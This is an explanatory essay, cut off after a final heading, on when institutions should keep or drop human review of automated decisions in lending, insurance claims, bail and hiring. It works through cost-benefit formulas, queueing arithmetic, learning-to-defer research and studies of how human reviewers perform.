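# When institutions remove human judgment from automated decisions: the economics, the cases and the feedback loops

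## What does it mean to call human judgment a bottleneck?

Banks, insurers, welfare agencies, trading firms and armed forces use software to decide individual cases, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a claim, stop a benefit, sell a share or fire at a target. An automated decision system is software that produces such decisions, or recommendations that normally become decisions. It can be a table of rules that a clerk could follow by hand or a model trained on millions of past cases. Institutions that adopt one often keep a person to approve decisions, monitor the system or hear complaints. That person must be paid and takes time, and as the software gets faster, the human step makes up a growing share of the total cost and time. The institution can then shorten that step, reduce it to a formality or remove it. Whether that is rational, and for whom, depends on what the person contributed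 and who bears the consequences of mistakes.

An institution that automates decisions risks losing human deliberation, which means that a person weighs the particulars of a case before a decision takes effect. Sitting at the desk or clicking "approve" does not amount to deliberation. The economist Herbert Simon drew much the same line in *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality*, where he called behaviour procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". His test concerns how a decision is reached, so an official who approves a recommendation without reading it fails the test even if the recommendation is correct.

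A bottleneck is the step whose capacity limits the output or speed of the whole process. Calling human judgment a bottleneck means that cases wait for it, which leaves open whether it is worth the wait. The surgeon is the bottleneck of an operating theatre, but surgery still requires one. People who call human review a bottleneck often mean both that it is slow and that it adds little. We can establish the first claim with arithmetic, but the second requires evidence about what reviewers catch.

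### One loan application, three arrangements

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of $10,000. The bank's software reads her income, her debts and her credit score, and recommends refusal.

With a human in the loop, her application now waits for a loan officer to open the file. No letter goes out until the officer either confirms the system's refusal or replaces it with an approval. Replacing the system's output is called an override, whether or not the officer is right.

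With a human on the loop, the software sends the refusal at once. The officer monitors decisions as they go out, perhaps on a screen that flags unusual ones, and can stop or reverse any of them. The officer considers the applicant's case individually only if something about it stands out.

The software sends the refusal without anyone at the bank looking at it. People chose the data and set the cut-off score, but they did so months earlier and for all applicants together.

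A bank can also mix these arrangements. Under selective review, a person decides only some cases, such as those close to the cut-off, and the software decides the rest.

The labels are coarse, because two officers who are both "in the loop" may have very different powers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts the arrangements by what the person's answer can change. It counts a question to a human as real only if different replies can lead to different outputs. If the person can only halt the machine, the paper calls the arrangement trivial monitoring. In the bank, that would be an officer who can only release or block the software's decision. An officer who picks one of several possible offers performs an endpoint action. In the fullest form, involved interaction, the officer asks the applicant for payslips, enters them, looks at the new result and asks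 again. The scheme fits lending imperfectly, since blocking an approval leaves the applicant without a loan, which is an outcome for her even if the formalism counts it as none. It still shows why "a human approves every decision" is a weak description of a safeguard.

### Removal in law and removal in fact

An institution removes human judgment formally when its procedure has no person make the decision. It can also remove judgment in practice, when a person still signs off on decisions but no longer examines them. This is usually called rubber-stamping.

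A European case shows how much the formal account of who makes a decision can differ from what happens in practice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them significantly, and its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and passes this score to lenders. A lender turned down a woman after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her, and she asked the agency to explain her score. SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

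That was formally correct, but the German court that heard her case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's application when the score is insufficient. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that where a lender draws strongly on such a score, the automated calculation of the score is itself the decision. The CJEU reasoned that the narrower reading would leave a loophole in the law. The agency would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it does not know how the score was calculated.

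Agreement "in almost all cases" suggests that human judgment has been removed in practice, but doesn't prove it. If a system is right 98 times in 100, careful officers will agree with it about 98 times in 100, and their record will look much like that of officers who never open the file. A bank could tell the two apart by slipping known errors among the recommendations and measuring the catch rate, which is the share of those errors that officers find and correct.

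### Scarce attention before computers

People wanted to save on deliberation long before software existed. Herbert Simon treated attention as a resource that organisations have to ration. In a 1971 essay, excerpted in the Conversable Economist blog post *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he argued that information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. Simon concluded that a new computer or department relieves the rest of the organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out.

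A loan system that reads forty data fields and returns only the word "refuse" saves the loan officer's attention, while one that returns a ten-page risk report for each applicant may leave her with more to read than before. But the short output saves attention because it leaves out the particulars of the case, so the officer has nothing to deliberate about. To examine the case properly, she would have to reopen the forty fields, which would cancel the saving.

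Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), described large organisations as machinery for coping with the limits of what people can comprehend and compute. He named several ways to make an unmanageable decision manageable. One is to accept a satisfactory option instead of searching for the best, which he called satisficing. Another is to replace a broad goal with a tangible subgoal whose achievement can be measured. Organisations also split a decision among specialists and coordinate them through lines of authority. A bank does all of this when it sets a minimum score instead of looking for the best possible borrowers, and has one department apply that score.

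Institutions first did much of this work on paper. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Control Through Communication*, a history by JoAnne Yates, managers of growing manufacturing firms adopted methods from the railroads from the 1870s and ran the work through standardised procedures. Beniger and Nass (1984) call selecting and structuring information to make it easier to process later "preprocessing". A printed form does this by reducing an applicant's circumstances to a dozen boxes. Beniger's *The Control Revolution* (1986) argues that institutions can control people more easily when they have less information about them to handle.

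Rules and routines can reflect earlier thought, and Daoud (2017) objects to the now common reading of Simon's routines as mindless repetition. Someone deliberated when the bank wrote its lending rule, and each later use saves repeating that work. A rule can also protect deliberation. Simon's father taught him never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman, a rule that takes no thought to follow and gives him a night to think.

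A clerk who applied a lending rule by hand had to read each form, and could notice when the rule fitted an applicant badly. The institution paid nothing extra for this, because it already needed someone to process the forms. Once software does the processing, the institution has to pay separately for someone to look for such cases.

### How a human step limits a process

Suppose a decision takes 100 minutes from start to finish, and human review takes 20 of them. Engineers now speed up everything except the review. If review takes a share *r* of the original time and the rest becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

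1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With *r* at 20 percent it gives the following.

| Everything else becomes | Total time | Overall speed | Review's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| no faster | 100 min | 1× | 20% |
| 2 times faster | 60 min | 1.7× | 33% |
| 10 times faster | 28 min | 3.6× | 71% |
| 100 times faster | 20.8 min | 4.8× | 96% |
| instantaneous | 20 min | 5× | 100% |

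However good the software gets, the process never runs more than five times as fast as it did at the start. The last column shows why pressure on the reviewer grows even though the reviewer has not changed. Once the rest runs ten times faster, another tenfold improvement in the software saves 7.2 minutes a case, while halving the review saves 10. Cutting review time may also need only a memo, rather than the engineering project that faster software requires.

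Hiring more reviewers does not lift this limit, because a reviewer still spends 20 minutes on each case. It does raise the number of cases the office can handle in a day, which is a separate limit.

Take a review desk that can finish 1,000 cases a day on average, working through them one after another. Cases arrive at random, and some take longer than others. In the simplest textbook model of such a queue, the average time a case spends at the desk, waiting and handling together, is

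1 / (capacity − arrivals).

With 900 arrivals a day, this comes to 1/100 of a day, or just under five minutes of an eight-hour shift. With 990 arrivals, it is 1/10 of a day, or 48 minutes, so a 10% increase in workload makes the delay ten times as long. The average number of cases at the desk rises from 9 to 99, and at 1,000 arrivals the backlog grows without limit. Real offices have many reviewers working in parallel, so each case takes longer to handle and the total time rises by a smaller multiple, but waiting times still climb steeply as the desk nears capacity.

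*The Accelerated Swivel Chair* (Bhasker, 2026) describes the same problem in corporate computing. For about six decades, companies tried to eliminate "swivel chair" work, in which an employee reads something off one system and types it into another. The essay argues that AI systems bring people back to this kind of work, at machine volume, when they produce thousands of recommendations an hour that someone must check. It is an opinion piece with no measurements, but the arithmetic supports its central complaint. The arithmetic does not support its further claim that review merely moves errors around, because neither formula includes how many errors a reviewer catches.

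The two formulas also imply different remedies. If the problem is congestion, a small cut in the number of cases greatly reduces the delay. If the software settles a tenth of the 990 cases alone, the average time at the desk falls from 48 minutes to about four and a half. Removing another 99 cases saves only about two minutes more. Congestion is therefore a reason to make review selective, but a poor argument for abolishing it. The time a person needs to think becomes an objection in itself only where each decision has to be fast, as in trading or air defence.

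### Whose gain, and whose mind

Removing the reviewer is privately rational if the institution gains from it, and socially rational if the gains to everyone affected exceed the losses. In an invented example, review costs a bank $5 a case and prevents one wrongful refusal in every hundred cases, so each prevented error costs $500. A wrongful refusal loses the bank $300 in profit and costs the applicant $2,000 in more expensive credit elsewhere. For each error that review would have prevented, dropping review saves the bank a net $200 but leaves the bank and the applicant together $1,800 worse off.

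Conversely, a bank may gain from keeping a reviewer who catches no errors, because it can blame the reviewer who signed off. Chiodo and colleagues warn against this kind of scapegoating.

The psychology of the individual reviewer is a separate matter. An officer may approve files unread because months of sound recommendations have dulled her attention, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, or because her manager expects sixty files an hour. In the second case her judgment is not the problem, and training her to be more sceptical will not help, because the institution's quota causes the rubber-stamping.

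An institution may also make choices that are against its own interest. In the 1930s Simon studied the playgrounds of Milwaukee, which two agencies ran jointly, and found their heads constantly disputing how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. They could not compare returns because nobody could measure what either activity produced, so each pursued the subgoal he could see in his own work. Managers can make the same mistake with human review. A bank can measure files per hour precisely, but an error that an officer prevented leaves hardly any trace in the accounts. A manager who relies on files per hour may cut reviews that were paying for themselves.

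A hypothetical insurer's claims office illustrates these quantities. The office makes 100,000 decisions a month. Its automated system is wrong in 2 percent of cases, and each wrong decision causes a loss of $400. Reviewing a case costs $6, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors in the cases they review. The manager can have them review every claim, none, or a selection. The example does not specify how the $400 loss is split between the insurer and the claimant.

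## When does a human reviewer cost more than the errors prevented?

A human reviewer costs more than she saves when her wages, the delay and her own mistakes add up to more than the losses she prevents. Posner (1973) made a similar comparison for courts in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*. He took the purpose of legal procedure to be minimising the sum of error costs and direct costs. Error costs are the losses to society when a court gets a case wrong. Direct costs are the costs of reaching a decision, such as the time of judges, lawyers and litigants and the upkeep of the courthouse. He reasoned that, in general, nobody should want to spend another dollar on procedure to avoid 99 cents of error.

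Posner applied the idea to people facing deportation or the loss of a licence who want a trial-type hearing before an agency decides. Denying the hearing may make a mistake more likely. The agency should multiply that increase in probability by the cost of a mistake, and hold the hearing if the result exceeds the cost of the hearing. Posner thought that hearings would often be cheap, but admitted that such estimates would rarely be better than crude.

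The method requires a price for a wrongful deportation. Posner held that it is enough if someone could set such a price in principle, even where the law has an aim other than efficiency. The calculation leaves out a benefit for anyone who thinks the state owes a person a hearing regardless of its effect on accuracy. An institution that values the hearing for its own sake can add that value as another term, although Posner wanted to get away from arguments that invoke a "purely visceral sense of fairness".

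### The rule for a single case

The same reasoning applies to a person who checks an automated decision. Let *p* be the system's error rate, *q* the reviewer's catch rate and *L* the loss from one error. Reviewing a case then prevents an expected loss of *p·q·L*.

Against this stand three costs. The review itself costs *c*, and holding the case back costs *d*. The reviewer also overrides some decisions that were right. If she does this to a share *w* of the correct decisions, and each wrong override costs *M*, review pays when

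*p·q·L* > *c* + *d* + (1 − *p*)·*w·M*.

The formula includes the factor (1 − *p*) because the reviewer can introduce an error only when the original decision was correct. If we ignore delay and wrong overrides, review breaks even at an error rate of *c*/(*q·L*).

In the hypothetical claims office, reviewing an average claim costs $6 and prevents $4.80 of expected loss (0.02 × 0.6 × $400). The office therefore loses an average of $1.20 on each claim it reviews, or $120,000 a month if it reviews all 100,000.

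The break-even error rate is $6/(0.6 × $400), or 2.5 percent, which is only slightly above the actual 2 percent. With the other numbers fixed, reviewing everything would also break even if the catch rate were 75 percent, the loss per error were $500, or the review cost were $4.80. A modest mistake in any of these estimates could reverse the answer. The answer could also change if the institution values having a person look at each claim at more than $1.20, a benefit the formula omits.

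The two costs set aside so far make blanket review look worse. If holding a claim for review costs $2 in late payments and follow-up calls, the break-even error rate rises to 3.3 percent. Wrong overrides cost more. If reviewers wrongly override 1 percent of correct decisions, and each mistake costs $400, they add 0.98 × 0.01 × $400, or $3.92, to the average cost of reviewing a claim. Each month the reviewers would correct 1,200 wrong decisions and wrongly reverse 980 correct ones, so the office would pay $600,000 for 220 fewer errors, or about $2,700 for each error removed.

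Wrongly overriding 1 percent of correct decisions cancels much of the benefit of catching 60 percent of wrong ones, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1.

All these figures count the whole $400. An insurer that leaves most of it with claimants would use a smaller *L* and stop reviewing sooner.

Some claims are too small to review at any error rate. Reviewing a wrong decision prevents only 60 percent of the loss on average, so a $6 review of a claim with less than $10 at stake costs more than it saves, even if the decision is certainly wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads figures from financial documents, derives a similar limit. It concludes that using one confidence threshold for all fields is generally a mistake, because a wrong figure does more harm in some fields than in others.

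### Reviewing only the risky cases

The office's choice changes if its software can rank claims by risk. Suppose the riskiest 10 percent of claims contain 70 percent of the errors. Those 10,000 claims contain 1,400 errors, an error rate of 14 percent. Reviewers catch 840 of them, which prevents $336,000 in losses at a cost of $60,000, for a net gain of $276,000 a month.

The table adds decision costs and error costs together, as Posner proposed, leaving out delay and wrong overrides.

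| Arrangement | Cost of review | Errors left | Cost of those errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 2,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Review every claim | $600,000 | 800 | $320,000 | $920,000 |
| Review the riskiest 10% | $60,000 | 1,160 | $464,000 | $524,000 |

Selective review leaves 360 more errors than full review. Removing them would take another $540,000 of reviewers' time, or $1,500 for each $400 error.

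The risk score only has to rank claims somewhat better than chance for the review to break even. Reviewing 10,000 claims pays for itself if they contain 250 errors, or 12.5 percent of all errors, and a random tenth of the claims would contain 10 percent on average.

Reviewers should continue down the ranking until the next group of claims has an error rate below 2.5 percent. If the second-riskiest tenth holds 300 errors, its error rate is 3 percent and reviewing it gains another $12,000. If the third tenth holds 100 errors, reviewing it loses $36,000. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves more generally that if an office always picks the cases with the largest expected saving, each addition to its review capacity brings a smaller gain than the last.

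According to the same paper, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the system on the particular cases she receives. In the claims office, the safest 90,000 claims contain only 600 errors. Reviewers would correct 360 of these, but if they wrongly override 1 percent of the 89,400 correct decisions, they would create 894 new ones. Review would therefore make decisions worse on most of the office's claims, even if the reviewers were unpaid. On the riskiest tenth, wrong overrides cost only $34,400, and selective review still gains $241,600.

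### From the reject option to learning to defer

Engineers reached much the same rule while building machines to recognise patterns. A machine that reads hand-printed forms, for example, can have a "reject option", which lets it pass a smudged character to a typist instead of guessing. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for using this option and worked out how the error rate depends on the share of cases rejected. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates the cost version of his rule, under which a machine should abstain when its expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining.

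For the claims office, that would mean sending a claim to a person whenever the chance of error exceeds $6/$400, or 1.5 percent. The threshold is lower than 2.5 percent because this version uses a flat price for abstaining and assumes reviewers catch every error. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the idea, with the same simplification, to an AI system's answer that has a 30 percent chance of being faulty. The answer should go to a person if review costs 20 percent of the loss it prevents, and should go out unreviewed if review costs 40 percent.

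Abstaining is often acceptable because someone else can take over. *Learning with Rejection* gives the example of a telephone system that routes a caller to a customer representative. But that person may find the same cases hard. A blurred medical report can be as unreadable to the claims handler as it is to the software, and sending it to her then adds cost with little benefit.

Research on "learning to defer" trains software to decide when a person would do better. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with first framing the problem this way. Later methods choose among several experts, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists others that handle experts not seen in training. All of this requires knowing how people perform on different kinds of case, which costs money to find out. Most earlier methods assume that the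 software can freely consult the experts during training, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* addresses the expense of doing so.

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) showed the benefit of dividing cases well between doctors and an algorithm. The task was to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. Several doctors had graded each test image independently, and a grade that doctors agreed on after discussion counted as correct. Individual doctors erred in about 5.5 percent of cases and the algorithm in about 4 percent. On these averages alone, full automation would be the better choice.

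The researchers trained two more neural networks, one to predict the algorithm's errors and one to predict the doctors'. They ranked images by the difference between the two predictions, gave the algorithm the images where its advantage looked greatest, and divided the doctors' gradings among the rest. With the best division, the error rate fell to about 3.5 percent. The doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on about 5 percent of the images. Automating the easy images also freed doctors to give second opinions on the hard ones. So a person who is worse than the machine on average can still be worth keeping for some cases.

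The experiment reassigned grades that doctors had already given, so it could not show how doctors would behave if they received only difficult images. It also held their total effort fixed and did not estimate its cost. An office that wants to cut its wage bill would need a different calculation, though it could use the same ranking.

Raghu and colleagues also considered a planner who regards a machine's mistake as much worse than a doctor's. Even this planner might still automate some images, because the algorithm made no mistakes on the 44 percent with the lowest predicted error. Ranking images by the algorithm's own uncertainty, which takes no extra work to obtain, picked out an error-free 35 percent. A hospital would need to check fresh images before relying on these figures, because an algorithm that makes no errors in one sample may still make some outside it.

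How much human review a system needs depends on whether it can identify its own likely mistakes. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of medical records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. For each system, they looked for the cheapest review policy that would raise accuracy to a target, then tested that policy on cases they had held back. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. But to reach 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2 percent of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6 percent, which would cut the cost of review by about a quarter.

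An institution can also set a limit on missed errors instead of pricing them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) gives methods for reviewing as few decisions as possible while letting no more than a chosen share of errors go unreviewed. The guarantee holds even if the software's confidence scores are poor, but it assumes that the reviewer is always right. In the claims office, 30 percent of errors escape review and reviewers miss 40 percent of the rest, so 58 percent of all errors go uncorrected.

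### Where averages mislead

The claims office's answer depends on three assumptions, any of which can be wrong: errors are separate events, their average loss is known, and someone can express that loss in dollars.

Records that miss a rare, very large loss make human review look less valuable than it is. Suppose an ordinary error costs $300, but one error a year costs an additional $2.4 million. Across 24,000 errors a year, that loss raises the average from $300 to $400. A manager who has only eleven quiet months of records will estimate $300. Even the correct average may be a poor guide if the office couldn't survive the $2.4 million loss. Chatrath and colleagues allow for this by adding a second constraint to their search for the cheapest policy, such as a cap on the average loss in the worst few outcomes.

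If the office can recognise the dangerous claims by their size, it should rank claims for review by expected loss. A $200,000 claim with a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing the full amount justifies spending up to $120 on review if reviewers catch 60 percent of errors. Ranking by the probability of error alone would put that claim near the bottom.

Different claims handlers make different mistakes, but one software fault can affect every claim of a certain type. Reynolds (2026) warns in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that when institutions copy one AI component into high-volume use, an unsupported assumption about it can become a repeated and correlated failure. Suppose the software misreads a medical code and causes 1,500 of the office's 2,000 monthly errors. Under the formula, catching one error is worth $400, but a reviewer who notices the pattern and gets the software fixed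 saves $600,000 a month.

That is a strong reason to keep some human review, though it doesn't require reviewing every claim. The fault affects 1.5 percent of claims. If reviewers catch it 60 percent of the time, a random sample of about 330 claims gives a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once, for roughly $2,000. This works only if somebody looks for patterns among the corrections, because fixing one file at a time leaves the fault in place. Reviewers must also be able to recognise the error. If their screens also show the misread code as correct, they will never catch this fault, and a larger sample won't help.

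Review before a decision is worth less when errors can be corrected afterward. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim, for example, can pay it later. Suppose complaints eventually correct half of the office's errors, and the loss on each of those falls from $400 to $100. The average loss per error drops to $250, and the break-even error rate for review beforehand rises to 4 percent. A working complaints system is a partial substitute for review, provided that the people harmed know of the error and complain.

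An irreversible decision can't be corrected afterwards in this way. If the office pays a fraudulent claimant who then disappears, or an army fires at the wrong building, none of the loss can be recovered. A human on the loop who notices the mistake afterwards has a catch rate of zero for that decision. The review has to come before the action, and the main argument against it is then the delay it causes. The same office can sensibly require human approval for large payments to new bank accounts while leaving refusals to the software and an appeals desk.

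In the claims office, 600 errors are in claims that the software rates as safe. If nobody reviews those claims, the office never learns how many errors they contain, and it won't notice when its estimate that the riskiest tenth of claims holds 70 percent of all errors goes out of date. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a study of software that pays to consult experts, describes a related gap. The software may learn how its own answers turned out, but it generally cannot learn how well an expert would have done on a case it never sent.

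*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI-assisted review in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. In its main scenario, AI flags 80 percent of the errors it is able to detect, and reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors flagged. If AI instead flags all the errors it is able to detect, 21 jurisdictions reach the study's target when staff review only flagged cases, and 27 reach it when staff also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. Reviewing unflagged cases still helps because the software can't detect some types of error. The simulation uses assumed rates, so its results indicate the direction of the effect better than its size.

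Rare situations pose a similar difficulty. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, examined a multinational company's log of 251,734 purchases to see where past records could support automation. They described each step by the type of item, its value and whether a person or a machine had acted. Only 1.65 percent of next-step decisions fell into combinations of these features with fewer than 50 past examples, but 12.5 percent fell into combinations with fewer than 1,000. A low overall error rate is weak evidence that those decisions are accurate. Pal and Bhattacharya would send a case to a person if similar cases are rare, if past practice varied widely or if a lot of money is at stake.

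### How many clean files before review can stop?

The remaining assumption is that the office knows its error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) examines what happens when a reviewer has the wrong figure, and how much evidence an institution needs before it stops checking. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

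In Lijo's model, the reviewer chooses how long to check a draft. Suppose finding an error when there is one takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten minutes, and missing it wastes ten hours. Checking then takes more time than it saves if fewer than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, the best checking time rises with the logarithm of the error rate, from about four minutes at 2 percent to about twelve at 10 percent.

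In the model, a reviewer who chooses her checking time this way lets errors through at the same 0.85 percent rate, however bad the drafts are. If the software improves from 10 percent errors to 2 percent, she checks for less time, and the finished work contains as many errors as before. Better software therefore only speeds up the work until the drafts' error rate drops below the threshold, after which the finished work also improves. The exact result depends on an assumption about how quickly people find errors, and it weakens under other assumptions.

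Overestimating a system's reliability can waste more time than underestimating it. A reviewer who thinks the system is ten times more reliable than it is can lose 33.5 minutes a draft, including the time lost to later damage, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable wastes only seven minutes on extra checking. An institution unsure of its system's error rate should therefore lean towards review.

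Lijo then ran an experiment with an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer instead of a person. It checked one-page draft briefs containing nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts. The reviewer could look up figures one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5 percent, of drafts were wrong.

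When told the true error rate, the model roughly followed this arithmetic. At 2 percent it left three in four drafts unchecked, and from 10 percent upwards it checked every figure. Lijo then told it that 3 percent of drafts were wrong when 30 percent were. It made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate. At the stated values, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later damage. A person might react differently, and the model faced no penalty for its mistakes.

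The experiment also compared costs with and without review. In one arrangement, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, drafted the briefs and Sonnet reviewed them; in the other, Sonnet wrote the briefs alone. No errors got through in either arrangement in 20 sets of filings, but the reviewed arrangement cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. The reviewer checked every figure in every draft and found nothing to correct. The difference in cost is not due to review alone, because the two arrangements used different models to write the drafts.

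Under Lijo's rule, an institution can skip human review once it has audited enough files without finding an error. The number needed is about 3 divided by the tolerable error rate. If the true error rate were 2.5 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 120 files would be 0.975^120, or just under 5 percent, so a clean run of 120 is good evidence that the rate is lower. At Lijo's threshold of 4.5 percent, the rule requires about 67 clean drafts. Haiku had produced 140, so the review was unnecessary at those stakes.

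The claims office has a break-even error rate of 2.5 percent, so the rule requires 120 audits without an error. The office would probably fail this test. Its true error rate is 2 percent, low enough to make reviewing every claim a waste of money, but it has only a 9 percent chance of drawing 120 files without an error. The rule suits systems with error rates far below break-even. An office just below break-even needs a larger sample that allows for some errors. By the usual statistical standard, the claims office would need to audit about 2,600 files to have an even chance of showing that its error rate is below 2.5 percent. At $6 each, those audits would cost less than $16,000, compared with $120,000 a month for unnecessary review.

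The audits must also catch more errors than ordinary review does. Lijo's rule assumes that an auditor finds every error, but the office's reviewers find only 60 percent. If they carried out the 120 audits at their usual standard and found no errors, the office could rule out only error rates above about 4 percent, and a 4 percent rate is well within the range where reviewing every claim saves more than it costs.

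## Do human reviewers make automated decisions better?

The 60 percent of errors that reviewers catch in the hypothetical claims office is an assumption. Researchers have measured what real people add, usually by comparing a person working alone, the software working alone, and a person who sees the software's output and then decides. People may make better decisions with the software than without it, but still do worse than the software alone. An institution that already has the software therefore needs to know whether adding a person improves its decisions.

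On average, people did not make automated decisions better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all on AI systems older than today's. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

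| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

Automated decision systems mostly choose among fixed options, and institutions have the most reason to adopt one when it outperforms their staff. The last row of the table is therefore the most relevant to them. In that row, adding a person made results worse by about half a standard deviation.

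Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with experiments on two tasks, in each of which an AI was right 73 percent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept its every suggestion. People identifying birds scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference on average.

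These averages mostly describe systems in which a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Over 95 percent of the systems worked this way, and only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The comparison is also somewhat harsh, because an institution must choose between person and machine before it knows which will do better. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to how any single office would do.

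Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons included AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the work, although this could reflect other differences between the experiments.

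AI agents found and read the papers for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update included only peer-reviewed work, which takes so long to publish that few of the experiments can have used the newest models. The clinical audits by Chatrath and colleagues did use 2026 models, but they examine how many cases need review rather than how well reviewers perform.

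### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Participants in experiments usually have little at stake, but the managers studied by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li had to work with the people they chose. Their 2018 paper, *Discretion in Hiring*, covers 15 companies that employed low-skilled service workers and introduced an online test for applicants. The test rated each applicant's likely job performance as green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could overrule them. After the companies introduced the test, new workers stayed about 15 percent longer, which matters in jobs that people often leave within months.

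The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If they had made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. Green applicants whom a manager passed over and hired later also stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them.

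Where the companies had records of output, Hoffman, Kahn and Li found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers, which would have been a reasonable trade. Their results are strong evidence against frequent overrides but weaker evidence against allowing any, because a manager who overrules the test once a year for an excellent reason would barely affect the comparison.

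### Decisions whose outcomes nobody sees

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied about 750,000 of these decisions made between 2008 and 2013, when state law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. They used part of the records to train software to predict that risk.

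*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) estimated that following the software's ranking could cut missed court dates by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 42 percent fewer people without increasing missed dates. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the software placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

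Such estimates face the selective-labels problem. The records show whether a released defendant came back to court, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. Similarly, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. The judge releases 60 of them and jails the other 40, who seemed agitated or had no family in the courtroom. Six of the 60 miss their court date, so software trained on the records predicts a 10 percent risk for everyone in the group, or four missed dates if the other 40 go free. If the signs the judge noticed do predict missed dates, the true figure might be 16. A simulation that releases all 40 would then undercount missed dates by 12, and the software would look better than the judge because the data didn't include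 what the judge saw.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing judges. New York's courts assigned cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 and a strict one releases 80. The software can choose the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, which leaves 80 released defendants in each group. The outcomes of all 90 are on record, so the researchers can count missed court dates without guessing. In such comparisons, the software's choices would have prevented more missed dates than the strict judges' choices did.

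The method can only estimate the effects of jailing more people than a lenient judge would, not of releasing defendants whom even lenient judges jail. The evidence that judges release some very risky people is therefore stronger than the estimate that the city could jail 42 percent fewer people, which depends on assumptions about whether jailed defendants would have missed court.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

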